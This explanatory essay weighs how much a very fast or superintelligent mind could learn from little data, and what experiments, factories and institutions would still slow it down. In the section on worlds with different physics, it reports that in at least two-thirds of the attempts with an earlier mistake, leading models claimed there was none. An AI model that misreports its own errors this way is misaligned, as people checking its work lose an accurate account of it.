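Yudkowsky sometimes hears the objection that there is a theoretical limit to how much anyone can deduce from a finite amount of data. He agrees, and says the limit is that each new bit can be expected to eliminate at most half of the remaining probability.

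To see why, suppose that hypotheses with a total probability of *p* predict that the next bit will be 1, and that all the others predict 0. With probability *p* the bit is 1, which eliminates the other 1 − *p*. With probability 1 − *p* it is 0, which eliminates *p*. On average the bit eliminates

*p*(1 − *p*) + (1 − *p*)*p* = 2*p*(1 − *p*),

which is largest when *p* is ½, and then equals ½. A surprising bit can eliminate far more, but surprises are rare. If *p* is 1%, a 1 would eliminate 99% of the probability, but the average is only about 2%.

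At best, 20 bits can single out one hypothesis from about a million equally likely ones. A webcam frame with a million pixels at 24 bits each contains 24 million bits. Some of Yudkowsky's defenders estimate that general relativity takes a few thousand bits to write down, so by this count a single frame contains thousands of times as many bits as are needed to single out the theory.

The bit count is misleading, as Yudkowsky himself explains. Repeated information counts only once, and an observer learns nothing about a quantity from a bit that is uncorrelated with it. titotal, a computational physicist, makes the same point with a camera. In a dark room with the lens cap on, a 400-megapixel camera takes a picture hardly more informative than a Game Boy's. Most of the bits in a video of an apple describe the apple's skin, the lighting and the sensor noise.

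### Solomonoff induction

To show how far people are from the limit, Yudkowsky refers to Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of learning from data. Ray Solomonoff, who also wrote the equations for a growing community of artificial researchers, devised it in the 1960s. The method treats every possible computer program as a hypothesis about where the data come from. It works as follows:

1. Give each program a starting weight that halves with every extra bit of length, so that short programs begin with the most weight.
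2. Run all the programs, and discard any whose output disagrees with the data so far.
3. Predict the next bit by letting the remaining programs vote according to their weights.

Suppose the data are 01010101. One program prints "01" forever. Another prints "01" four times and then only 1s, and is 20 bits longer because it has to specify when to change. Both fit the data, but the shorter program has 2²⁰ (about a million) times as much weight. The method therefore gives a high probability to the pattern continuing, but keeps the alternative until the data rule it out.

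Nobody can carry out this method, because there are infinitely many programs and no general way to tell which of them will ever finish. Yudkowsky adds that, taken literally, it would create every conscious being that a computer could simulate. He uses it only as an upper limit. He says the physicists in his story do not come close to that limit, and he would bet, though not at extreme odds, that no superintelligence will either. But he points out that a limit can be very high, as with a supernova, whose power is limited but still far too great for a fireproof suit to be any use.

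Solomonoff induction also makes the apple claim look less impressive. It gives some weight to general relativity before any frames are observed, because some programs calculate what the theory predicts. Being "under consideration" is therefore meaningful only if the theory has a reasonable share of the weight. If a program that uses general relativity is 1,000 bits longer than one that simply moves the apple down at a constant acceleration, its weight is smaller by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰¹. If both programs fit all three frames, the frames don't change this ratio.

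A program must also produce the picture, so it has to describe the camera, the light and the apple as well as the laws of physics. In the discussion of titotal's criticism, one commenter argued that this extra description would be much longer than the laws. The method might then select stranger laws that are easier to connect to the picture. Another commenter thought that the whole description might still fit into a few megabytes, and that a gigabyte of video could be enough to find it, but nobody has done the calculation.

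### A physicist's objection

titotal published the most detailed criticism of the apple claim in 2023. It answers a stronger claim than Yudkowsky's sentence makes, namely that a superintelligence would think Newton's law of gravity very probable after three frames, and general relativity fairly probable after one frame of an apple and one of grass. titotal mentions the weaker reading, on which the superintelligence only thinks of the equations, but considers it uninteresting, since a monkey at a typewriter could produce them too.

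titotal accepts that the first few frames would teach a superintelligence a lot. If the apple turns slightly between two frames, patches near its middle move further than patches near its edge. Some patches disappear on one side while new ones appear on the other. This is enough to guess that the red area is a solid object in three dimensions. But the gains soon shrink, because the twenty-first frame of a falling apple contains almost nothing that the first twenty did not.

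The main difficulty is that Newton's law says all masses attract each other, and a webcam cannot see this happen. Take two apples of 0.1 kilograms each, half a metre apart. The force between them is

6.67 × 10⁻¹¹ × 0.1 × 0.1 ÷ 0.5² ≈ 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons.

In ten seconds, with no other forces acting, the gravitational pull between the apples would move each one just over a millionth of a millimetre. (titotal's figure is about ten times smaller, apparently because it omits a division by the apple's mass, but either movement would be too small for a webcam to detect.) A gentle breeze pushes an apple about seven billion times harder than that pull. When Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between objects in the 1790s, he needed lead balls of about 160 kilograms, a very sensitive balance, and an enclosure to keep out draughts.

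The webcam shows two apples falling side by side without approaching each other. To an observer who does not know there is a planet underneath, this looks like evidence against Newton's law. The camera might be on an accelerating spaceship, or the ground might pull on everything with a constant force. Neither explanation requires an unseen object some 10²⁵ times heavier than anything in the picture. The observer also could not tell that gravity weakens with distance, because it changes by only about seven parts in a billion over a fall of 2.2 centimetres.

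titotal's article includes a picture of an apple and one of some grass, and invites readers to work out how a superintelligence could get from them to general relativity. Near the end titotal reveals that both are computer graphics, made by software that contains neither Newton's theory of gravity nor Einstein's. A mind that confidently deduced general relativity from these pictures would have been wrong about where they came from.

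### What the defenders get right

One of titotal's rival explanations, that the camera is on a spaceship, helps Yudkowsky's case. Einstein arrived at general relativity partly by imagining someone in a closed lift who cannot tell whether it is standing on a planet or accelerating through empty space. An observer who considered the spaceship explanation would already have this idea. The two apples support it because they fall at the same rate, as everything in a room should if gravity resembles the room's acceleration. So it seems plausible that a very able mind could get surprisingly close to general relativity by watching apples.

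Einstein had far more evidence than falling apples when he developed general relativity. He knew the laws of electricity and magnetism, and he had already built special relativity on the constant speed of light. He also knew that Mercury's orbit was turning by about 43 arcseconds a century (roughly a hundredth of a degree) more than Newton's theory could explain.

One defender replied to titotal that general relativity may be about as simple as Newton's theory for a mind that finds curved geometry as natural as people find flat geometry. Its central equation is short. Programmers would simulate a falling apple with the law that is quickest to calculate with, which may not be the simplest to state. titotal answered that general relativity looks simple to someone who knows what Einstein knew, but not to someone who has seen three frames, and this seems right. The defender did not want to defend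 the three-frame claim, and thought Yudkowsky sometimes claims much more than his larger point needs.

Other readers suggested starting from the light in the picture rather than the apple's fall. Drops of water on the apple bend light, and a theory of light might lead to relativity, as it did for Einstein. But a webcam reduces the light at each point to three numbers, for red, green and blue, and loses most of the detail a physicist would want.

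Astronomy shows how much people can deduce from a little evidence. When a star dims slightly at regular intervals, astronomers can work out the size and orbit of a planet they have never seen. But they rely on laws that physicists established through centuries of experiments and observations. Someone who had the same measurements but knew no physics would learn only that the star dims. A little evidence is therefore most useful to those who already know a lot, as the civilisation is usually imagined to.

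titotal agrees that no real AI would have to start from a few frames of video. The criticism that survives is that some conclusions depend on a particular measurement, and more thought cannot replace it. A civilisation of fast minds might list every reasonable theory of gravity in an afternoon and still need a new experiment to choose between them.

### Decoding contests

In June 2022, people on an internet forum were arguing about whether anyone could decode a message like the one in Yudkowsky's story. One of them posted a file, supposedly from a friend at NASA, and gave the others two weeks to work out what process had produced it. They were allowed to work together, and they solved it in two days.

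The file contained 2,095 numbers of 64 bits each, or about 17 kilobytes. One participant tried reading it as floating-point numbers, the usual format in which computers store decimals, and found that every value was between about −4 and 4.2. It began

1.3, 2.1, −0.5, 0.65, 1.05, 0.675.

Participants noticed that a number often came just before its negative. The person who found the solution also saw that some numbers were half of an earlier one. The rule takes the next two numbers, *x* and *y*. If either has an absolute value above 2, it adds *x*/2 to the end of the list and moves forward one place. Otherwise it adds *xy* + 1, *x* − *y* and *y* − *x*, and moves forward two places. For example, −0.5 and 0.65 produce 0.675, −1.15 and 1.15. A program of fewer than twenty lines reproduced the whole file exactly.

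An ordinary compression program could only shrink the file to 59% of its size, although a few hundred characters of code explain all of it. Data can have a very short explanation that standard methods do not find.

The solvers had a great deal in common with the person who set the puzzle. They used the same number format and arithmetic, and they recognised 1.3 and 2.1 as the kind of numbers a person would choose. The people in Yudkowsky's story share nothing like this with the aliens. The setter later regretted using a standard format, and thought the contest was also too easy because the file contained every number the program had produced, whereas scientists usually see a few measurements from a much larger system.

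The setter still counted the result in favour of intelligence, which seems fair given how quickly people found the answer. But the setter also noted that one could easily make such a puzzle nearly impossible by using the output of a cryptographic random number generator. These generators can be short programs too, so knowing that a simple explanation exists does not mean anyone can find it.

The contest also did not test whether people can discover what data mean, because its numbers did not refer to anything. A sceptic in the original argument had described a megabyte of machine readings in a format that did not label them. An analyst could find patterns in such a file and compress it, but might never learn whether a particular number was a temperature or a voltage.

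A harder puzzle, *Challenge*, soon followed. Its program is about as short as the earlier one and uses only whole-number arithmetic, simple logic and lists, but it takes nearly ten minutes to run on a laptop. Testing a single guess could take as long, unless the solver rewrote the guess in a faster language. The setter wanted to show that people find it very hard to work out even fairly simple programs from their output, and would have been "shocked" if anyone had succeeded. The discussion contained no solution as of May 2024. This is only weak evidence that the puzzle is too hard for people, because many of the interested people had just spent their effort on the first one.

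### A pretend message from space

*Decryption of messages from extraterrestrial intelligence using the power of social media* (Heller, 2018) describes a much larger contest, held in 2016. Heller posted 1,902,341 binary digits on Twitter and Facebook as a pretend radio message from a star 50 light years away. He asked six questions about the senders, such as how tall they were and how long they lived.

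The message has 1,902,341 digits, which is a clue because that number is the product of three primes, 7 × 359 × 757. Someone who suspects that the digits form a rectangular picture has only six widths to try, apart from a single row or column. Rows of 359 digits produce seven pages of black and white pixels. The second page counts upwards in binary and the third lists prime numbers. Later pages contain pictures, including one of an alien, and give sizes and times in units that Heller derived from physical constants. The alien is 2.45 metres tall and lives for about 180 years.

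Heller received 305 responses in under six weeks, but these included wrong answers, requests for hints, insults and reports of unrelated contact with aliens, so the total can't be used to calculate a success rate. Sixty-six responses, from 71 people, were correct, and the first solutions arrived within a day. About half of the correct solutions were fully independent, while the others benefited from public discussion. Someone posted a spoiler on 7 May, and most of the responses that arrived after it were correct. One solver in the forum discussion *René Heller's SETI Decrypt Challenge* reports needing only a few hours and having had plenty of practice with binary numbers.

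Heller's questions also helped solvers, who knew from them to look for a height and a lifetime. Even so, many people mistook the message's travel time, which Heller had put next to a picture of a wave, for the time the wave takes to repeat. He accepts that a truly blind test is impossible on Earth, where sender and receivers have learned the same science. His contest is good evidence that people can decode a message designed to be understood by someone like themselves, but natural evidence, such as a falling apple, isn't designed to be understood.

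### The Einstein test

In February 2026 Demis Hassabis, who co-founded Google DeepMind, proposed a test for general AI. Developers would train a language model only on what people knew up to 1911 and see whether it could discover general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Several groups have since trained models on old texts.

In *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, the science journalist 张 (2026) describes the attempt closest to Hassabis's test. Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained a model called Machina Mirabilis on texts from before 1900, hoping it would arrive at quantum mechanics and both of Einstein's theories of relativity. Hla's prompts described things that physicists of the time could observe, such as the photoelectric effect, in which only light of a suitable colour knocks electrons out of metal. Hla also gave the model Einstein's thought experiment about the lift.

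The model occasionally came close to a correct answer. When asked about the photoelectric effect, it once suggested that light breaks up into many separate pulses, which resembles Einstein's 1905 explanation. It did not develop the idea, and most of its answers imitated the language of old physics books without explaining the observations. The prompts also contained part of the solution, since choosing which observations matter was part of the original discovery and the lift thought experiment was one of Einstein's own key ideas.

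Hla set GPT-1900 a harder task than Hassabis proposed. By 1911 Einstein had published special relativity and argued that gravity bends light, so a model trained on text up to that year could have read about half of the answer. GPT-1900 had neither work to learn from, and it was also very small, with 3.29 billion parameters. A sister model, *GPT-1905*, learned from about 40 billion tokens of books and newspapers.

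*A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) compared several historical models on multiple-choice science questions for schoolchildren. Most questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25%.

| Model | Latest text | Parameters | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.29 billion | 36.7% | 23.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.24 billion | 43.3% | 27.9% |
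| Talkie-1930 | 1930 | 13 billion | 55.8% | 35.6% |
| Qwen3-4B (a modern model) | 2025 | 4 billion | 77.4% | 51.6% |

GPT-1900 does no better than guessing on the harder questions, though some of them may concern things that nobody knew in 1900, which makes the comparison slightly unfair. The failure of such a small model is uninformative about what a superintelligence could do. We would not expect a child who failed a school science test to discover relativity, or conclude from the child's failure that the evidence was insufficient.

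Building a much larger historical model is difficult because too little old text survives in digital form. Luo and colleagues trained TypewriterLM on 54 billion tokens published between 1700 and 1913, going through the collection about two and a half times. Llama 3.1 8B, a modern model of similar size, trained on about 15 trillion tokens. Talkie-1930 trained on 260 billion, but Sloan (2026), in *Talkie and Claude (no, the other one)*, writes that it cannot really learn to program in Python, whereas a clever person from the 1930s presumably could.

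### Leaks from the future

A success would be far more informative than a failure, but only if no later knowledge had reached the model. Talkie-1930 correctly names the American president of 1936, and 张 reports that it can sometimes answer questions about the 1950s. Later knowledge can get into the training data because libraries often misdate books and modern editors add notes to old ones. Another historical model sometimes writes "Digitized by Google". Even Hla's standard base model was trained on some text from after 1900, according to *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, the description of a stricter version that Hla also trained.

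Luo and colleagues removed library stamps, web addresses and modern publishing details, but they do not think anyone can completely eliminate leaks from scanned books. They also worried that modern ideas could enter when the model was later trained to answer questions, because developers usually use answers written by people or modern AI models. They therefore took every answer from old documents, using only words from the source passage and a few common ones such as "the". Claude wrote 1,000 of the questions, and people checked them for modern knowledge. To test the result, Luo and colleagues measured how likely the model rated 2,344 historical events, and it rated events after 1913 as less likely.

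Hla's description of the stricter model lists a final stage of "discovery RL" (reinforcement learning), in which the model receives rewards for good answers. If the rewards favour answers that sound like modern physics, they can guide the model towards relativity even when its training text contains no physics from after the cutoff.

Even a clean success would mainly show that AI can do what Einstein did, because he already showed that the knowledge of 1915 was enough for general relativity. Developers could learn more about the evidence needed by moving the cutoff earlier. If a model reached relativity from the texts of 1870, it would show that physicists had enough evidence decades before anyone used it, as Yudkowsky's moral suggests.

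### Whether larger models would do better

Tom Zahavy, a Google DeepMind researcher, argues in *LLMs can't jump* (2026) that making language models larger would not be enough, because they are structurally incapable of inventing explanations, which philosophers call abduction. The models are good at finding patterns in many examples and increasingly good at proving what follows from given assumptions. But Einstein had few observations in which to find a pattern, and nobody can prove a theory's starting assumptions, so he had to invent an explanation.

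Zahavy's example partly supports Yudkowsky, because it shows someone getting a great deal from scarce data. Zahavy's argument also does not apply to minds in general. Solomonoff induction can favour a new theory on very little data, because it searches all possible explanations and gives simpler ones more weight. Zahavy's conclusion is therefore about how language models work, and results in mathematics have made it harder to defend. In May 2026 an AI disproved a conjecture Paul Erdős had made 80 years earlier. 张 quotes the computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan, who considers this a real conceptual advance because the AI introduced small new abstractions instead of just trying every possibility. He also says that it combined ideas already in the mathematical literature.

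Physics may be harder in this respect. In *Can AI Follow in Einstein's Footsteps?*, Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026) sort discoveries into new solutions, new laws and new mathematical frameworks, and list examples by people and by AI. They put only a question mark for new frameworks by AI. They think one reason is that researchers have recently built systems to predict accurately rather than to find principles.

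A model can predict accurately without the right theory. Mullainathan and colleagues trained a model on simulated planets that obeyed Newton's law of gravity, hoping it would recover the law. According to 张, the model instead produced a different wrong law for each planetary system. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) gives an extreme example. Simplified descriptions of a system are often tested on whether they can predict their own future. A description that replaces every state with zero passed this test for 124 of 129 chaotic systems, because its future is always zero.

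### Worlds with different physics

Experimenters can avoid leaks by inventing laws of nature that no book describes. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (Zhang, 2026) evaluates leading models from earlier that year on three worlds with different physics. One follows Aristotle's physics, which does appear in books. In another, force equals mass times velocity, rather than mass times acceleration as in Newton's physics. If you push an object steadily for twice as long in that world, it goes twice as far, whereas in ours it would go four times as far, starting from rest and without friction. The third, called Decay World, has unfamiliar laws in four areas of physics.

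A model first received 10 to 12 observations in everyday language and had to find rules that explained them. It then had to state the rules precisely, use them to make numerical predictions about new situations, and look for errors in its own work. Each stage began in a new session that contained only the model's earlier answers. Two AI judges marked the results, and if they disagreed too much, a person decided.

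Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro made 15 attempts between them in each world. Six succeeded in the world where force depends on velocity, six in Aristotle's, and none in Decay World. There the models almost always predicted correctly whether a quantity would rise or fall, but they often got the amount wrong because they reverted to the laws of real physics. In at least two-thirds of the attempts that contained an earlier mistake, the model reported that there was none.

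These models had read far more physics than Hla's. The 12 successes show that they can sometimes find unfamiliar laws from about a dozen observations. But their knowledge also hindered them, because it favoured laws that were false in the world they were studying. A well-informed civilisation could make the same mistake if it met something really new.

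## What thought cannot hurry: experiments, factories and institutions

Some questions need a new measurement, and a civilisation of fast minds would have to wait for the result like everyone else. Critics of the thought experiment say most questions people care about are like this. If they are right, what the civilisation could achieve in a year would depend mainly on how long the waits are and whether better planning can shorten them.

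### Thinkism

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, calls the opposite view "thinkism". *The Thinkism Fallacy*, a post on his blog The Technium, defines it as the belief that greater intelligence alone can solve problems. His main example is ageing. Nobody could work out how cells age by reading every paper ever published, because the papers do not contain the answer. Someone has to do experiments, and thinking faster does not speed up the processes in a living cell.

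Kelly makes the same point about physics in a longer essay from The Technium, *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*. He writes that if the best physicists became a thousand times smarter but had no particle collider, "they will know nothing new". He accepts that AI will speed up discovery significantly, partly by asking questions that no person would, but he denies that the discoveries will arrive as soon as the AI does.

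People often overlook what their evidence and materials already allow, so "nothing new" goes too far. *Think Twice* (2013), a reply to an earlier version of Kelly's argument, points out that the ancient Egyptians, Greeks and Romans had everything needed to build a hot-air balloon, yet the first historic flight was in 1783. A civilisation of fast minds would probably find many such missed inventions in its first few days, but Kelly could reply that a cure for ageing may not be among them.

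### Marginal returns to intelligence

Amodei also thinks the outside world would hold a country of geniuses back, but he wants to know by how much. He borrows an idea from economics. An air force needs planes and pilots, and if it has run out of planes, hiring more pilots achieves nothing. Economists would say that the marginal return to pilots is low. Amodei suggests studying the marginal returns to intelligence in the same way, by asking how much more would get done if we added intelligence and changed nothing else. He lists five things that could keep the returns low:

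- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells grow and animals age at a fixed rate, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
- **Missing data.** Particle physicists already have plenty of ingenious theories and too few measurements to choose between them.
- **Complexity.** Nobody can predict a chaotic system very far ahead.
- **Constraints from people.** Laws, habits and governments change slowly. Amodei thinks regulation or misplaced fear has held back nuclear power and supersonic flight, although both work.
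- **Physical laws.** Nothing travels faster than light, and a chip has room for only so many transistors.

Most of these limits loosen with time. Physicists who lack data can design a bigger collider, and biologists may find ways to learn from cells in a dish what they now learn from animals. Amodei therefore expects the limits to matter most at first, and less as the geniuses find ways round them.

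He expects progress in biology to become about ten times faster. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, such as the gene-editing tool CRISPR, drives over half of the field's progress. The same few researchers often make several of these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many could also have come sooner. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise they could edit genes with it.

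CRISPR is weaker evidence than it seems, because we now know which bacterial oddity was useful. A brilliant biologist in the 1980s would have had many oddities to choose from, and might have had to test a lot of them to find the right one.

Amodei is open to the idea of 1,000 years of biological progress in five to ten years, but very sceptical of 100 years in one, even though 1,000 years in ten is the same average pace. His reason is that many projects can run at once, but each takes a minimum amount of time. If a therapy needs five six-month rounds of experiments, it will take two and a half years whether the country is working on one therapy or ten thousand.

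### One drug, stage by stage

A new drug usually takes 10 to 15 years to get from discovery to approval, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery and Development*. Researchers look for a promising compound, test it on cells and animals, and then try it on people in three phases. They mainly check safety in phase I, look for signs that the drug works in phase II, and test it on a larger group in phase III. A regulator then reviews the results.

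*Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases* gives average lengths for the last four stages, which add up to 10.5 years. The table below includes an assumed 4.5 years for the first two, which brings the total to 15.

| Stage | Years today | Only the thinking speeds up | The drug works very well and everyone hurries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery and design | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Cell and animal tests | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
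| Phase I | 2.3 | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| Phase II | 3.6 | 3.1 | 0.3 |
| Phase III | 3.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| Review | 1.3 | 1.3 | 0.1 |
| Total | 15.0 | 11.0 | 2.0 |

The third column assumes that thinking, planning and analysis take up two years of the discovery stage and half a year of each of the next four, and that a fast civilisation cuts this time to almost nothing. The review stays the same length because officials still read at their own pace. On these assumptions, the drug takes 11 years instead of 15. Most of the saving comes from the first tenfold increase in speed, which shrinks the four years of thinking to about five months. At 10,000 times human speed, the same thinking takes three and a half hours.

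The last column uses Amodei's guess that a very good drug could get through trials and approval in about a year, and allows one more year for everything before that. The division between stages is invented. Amodei thinks trials take so long mostly because the average drug barely works, so doctors need a huge number of patients to detect a benefit. If a drug's effect is twice as large, a trial needs about a quarter as many patients. The mRNA vaccines against COVID worked very well and were approved in nine months, and Amodei thinks two months would have been enough.

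Some effects take years to appear, however good the drug is. To test a drug meant to prevent Alzheimer's disease, doctors might have to give it to healthy people and wait to see who falls ill. Amodei hopes that reliable early signs of ageing could shorten trials of anti-ageing drugs, but researchers would first have to show that those signs predict what happens later.

In *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, Teslo criticises Amodei for repeating the one-year guess in an interview, and argues that the biggest barriers are "rarely a lack of intelligence". Early figures support this for today's AI. Axios' *AI brings savings to clinical trials* (2026) reports a Tufts University analysis that found AI agents could shorten the clinical development of cancer drugs by about 10 weeks. That is only 2% of the 9.2 years listed in the table for the three phases.

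The table also follows a drug that succeeds, while only 7.9% of the drugs that enter phase I ever win approval. A civilisation could deal with this by testing many candidates at once. If each had an independent 7.9% chance, then 28 candidates would give

1 − (1 − 0.079)^28 ≈ 90%

chance of at least one approval, in the same time as a single attempt. But candidates for the same disease often rely on the same theory of what causes it, and if the theory is wrong they will all fail together. Someone also has to find patients for 28 sets of trials.

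As of July 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had not approved any drug that AI discovered, as Axios' *How AI is supercharging drug development* (2026) notes. This is weak evidence about how good the drugs are, because at the average pace a drug that entered phase I in 2020 would not win approval until 2030. One of the drugs furthest along in trials is rentosertib, a treatment for a disease that scars the lungs. *AI in Drug Discovery* reports that it showed signs of working in phase II, with larger trials still to come.

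### Getting more from each experiment

Kelly's critics reply that even if nobody can speed up a cell, a clever researcher can learn more in the same time. *Think Twice* suggests running more experiments, making them smaller and faster, and choosing them better.

Shrinking an experiment sometimes makes it quicker. A weight takes 3.4 seconds to fall from the top of the Leaning Tower of Pisa, which is about 56 metres high, but a grain in a tiny vacuum chamber falls one millimetre in 0.014 seconds. A physicist could do about 240 of the small experiments in the time the large one takes. In biology, shrinking experiments mainly lets researchers run more of them at once. One robotic system tests 1,536 compounds at the same time, using 23 billionths of a litre of each, although the cells take just as long to respond.

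*Think Twice* also suggests that a higher intelligence might learn from ten experiments what a lesser one learns from a thousand, though these figures are a guess. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, measured something similar for AI research. They gave each of 24 human experts a problem, such as choosing training data for a language model. The experts and the AI models they competed with could only describe the experiments they wanted. The same separate AI agent wrote the code and reported the results for everyone. Each attempt could use one advanced chip for up to 40 hours.

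The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human attempt at each problem, though the uncertainty range is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37. At 2.3 times the efficiency, it could reach a score in about 17 hours that took an expert the full 40. An average attempt cost $282 for the model and $9,123 for an expert, so the model could have done much more thinking and still cost less.

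Jaffe and Sherburn also tested whether more thinking between experiments helps. They made an earlier model, Opus 5.0, keep working while it waited for each result, until it had written at least 200,000 tokens or the experiment had finished. It began predicting results and deciding when it would abandon an experiment. Its efficiency rose by a factor of 1.38, but the uncertainty is large enough that the true effect could be zero. A civilisation of fast minds would have far more time to think between experiments, but this result is only weak evidence that the extra thinking would help.

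The problems in TasteVal were also unusually convenient, because researchers could quickly get a reliable score for each attempt. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the problems, the efficiency of two models fell by half or more, although four problems are too few to be sure of the size of the drop. They also checked 540 of the models' submissions for new ideas and found only components that were already in the literature. The human experts did not invent anything either, so the lack of new ideas may reflect the problems they all faced. Still, the 2.3 figure measures skill at choosing among known methods, and can't be used to estimate how quickly AI could make a discovery like CRISPR.

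If the same factor applied to the laboratory work in the drug example, the two years remaining in the first two stages would shrink to about 0.9, and the whole process would shrink from 11 years to 9.9. Choosing experiments better would speed up the trials less, because they already consist of a few large experiments.

Simulation might let the civilisation skip some experiments. Kelly replies that a simulation can run faster than the real thing only by leaving something out, and that people must still check it against reality in real time. This is true, but the missing details may not matter. Engineers design bridges without simulating every atom, and AI weather models forecast well even though they leave out small, fast events. These methods work because engineers and forecasters have had decades of results to check them against, whereas nobody has comparable records of how a completely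 new kind of drug affects the human body.

A mind can also save time by predicting which experiments are not worth doing. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from the results of earlier ones. The models have closed about half the gap between a naive guess (that the next score will equal the last) and the best anyone could do given random variation. On the current trend, they would close 90% of it by 2030.

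### Hands and factories that already exist

A civilisation that works through existing machines and willing people, like the one Amodei imagines, could start without first building its own laboratories. The limit would then be how many people and machines it could get and how quickly they could work.

*Think Twice* uses the Second World War to show how much can change when a society moves its resources into research. Within six years, governments produced jet aircraft, ballistic missiles, nuclear weapons and general-purpose computers. *Think Twice* estimates that innovation ran at three or four times its usual pace, though it calls the exact figure subjective. The estimate may also be too high, since engineers had done much of the early work on jets and rockets before the war. Still, the war shows that peacetime delays are partly a matter of priorities.

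Factories are harder to hurry, because manufacturers learn partly by making things. The price of solar panels has fallen more than 200-fold since 1976, while total installed capacity has risen more than 100,000-fold. Capacity has therefore doubled nearly 17 times, and the price has fallen by about 27% on average with each doubling. If a new kind of robot followed the same curve, its price would fall to a tenth only after total production had grown nearly 150-fold. A civilisation of fast minds might skip a few doublings by foreseeing some of the improvements, though nobody knows how many it could skip.

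These figures come from *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) by MacAskill and Moorhouse, who expect AI to overcome this obstacle eventually. Once robots can mine materials, build factories and assemble more robots, the number of human workers no longer limits how fast industry grows. But people would have to help build the first generations of robots, so MacAskill and Moorhouse expect a fairly gradual start.

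### A century in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse think advanced AI is more likely than not to produce a century of technological progress in ten years. To illustrate this, they imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 compressed into the decade after 1925. People walk on the Moon in mid-1929. The Second World War lasts about seven months, and the atomic bomb arrives about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum.

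The real crisis lasted 13 days. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that if they had been forced to decide within 24 hours, their course would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks".

Human thought and conversation would not speed up with everything else, so MacAskill and Moorhouse also describe a second version of the exercise, in which the century still lasts a hundred years but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. The same inventions arrive, but people have a tenth of the time to understand each one and decide what to do about it.

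Institutions also cause delays. After results from the Pfizer vaccine trial came out in 2020, the FDA took almost a month to hold its key meeting on emergency approval. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that one reason was a rule requiring the agency to announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead. If change were ten times faster, as much would happen in those 15 days as now happens in five months. A government could change such a rule in an afternoon, but it would first have to notice the problem, and some delays exist to give the public time to object.

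The prediction of a century of progress in a decade comes from a simple model of research, which allows for discoveries getting harder and researchers duplicating each other's work. Using this model, MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that total research effort would have to grow about 600-fold in ten years. They raise the requirement to 10,000-fold to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment. Their conservative scenario easily meets it, with research effort growing ten-million-fold in the ten years after AI matches human researchers.

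Their allowance for experiments is the weakest part of this argument. It assumes that enough extra thinking can make up for a shortage of experiments, which the drug example suggests is often false. Nobody can shorten a five-year trial to one year by thinking 10,000 times harder, unless the thinking produces a better drug or a different kind of trial. MacAskill and Moorhouse also reply that overall progress depends on the average across all fields, so a century of progress could come mostly from mathematics, computer science and other fields that rely on theory or simulation.

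### The slowest step

Many economists think the average across an economy's parts is the wrong measure of what it can produce. In 1986 the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart because of a faulty seal, and the quality of its other parts did not help. If an economy works like this, its weakest links limit its output.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, put this into an equation. Suppose production requires several tasks, and let *Y*₁, *Y*₂ and so on be the amount of each that gets done. Total output is

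*Y* = (*Y*₁^((σ−1)/σ) + *Y*₂^((σ−1)/σ) + …)^(σ/(σ−1)).

The number σ measures how easily one task can stand in for another. Jones and Tonetti set it below 1, which means that every task is essential. If σ is ½, the equation becomes

*Y* = 1 / (1/*Y*₁ + 1/*Y*₂ + …).

With ten tasks at a level of 10 each, output is 1. If machines raised nine of the tasks without limit and the tenth stayed at 10, output would rise only to 10. Amdahl's law gives the same tenfold limit for a project that is 10% serial.

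Jones and Tonetti fitted a fuller version of this model to the American economy since 1950. If AI continues the historical pattern of automation, economic growth in the model reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy instead behaves like the computer industry, where automation has been unusually fast, growth explodes, but only once machines have taken over the last essential task, around 2060.

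History partly supports this view. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes Jones's remark that a desktop computer now has about 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, while the people who use it are nowhere near 100 million times more productive. However, the forecasts depend on how many tasks machines have taken over each year, which nobody has recorded. Jones and Tonetti estimated this number by asking ChatGPT, and they call the measurement "heroic". Their main forecast also assumes that automation will continue roughly as it has before, which people who expect powerful AI deny.

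Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces much of the disagreement about AI and growth to weak links. Economists draw different conclusions from these links. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a model by Davidson and colleagues in which growth can run away despite bottlenecks if automation spreads quickly enough. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts that the last weak link will be people checking the AI's work, and argues that even 1% of essential human oversight would prevent runaway growth. This may be right, but by Amdahl's law a process that is 1% human could still become almost 100 times faster.

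MacAskill and Moorhouse's average makes sense for counting discoveries, because a new theorem adds to human knowledge even if medicine stands still. The economists' weakest link is a better guide to the production of goods. A new drug needs chemistry, factories, trials and approval, and an advance in one cannot replace another. A civilisation of fast minds could therefore produce a century of ideas long before it produced a century of goods. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, warns that weak links may also bring the dangers of AI forward even while they delay its benefits, because someone who wants to do damage needs to break only one link.

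### Mathematics, software and persuasion

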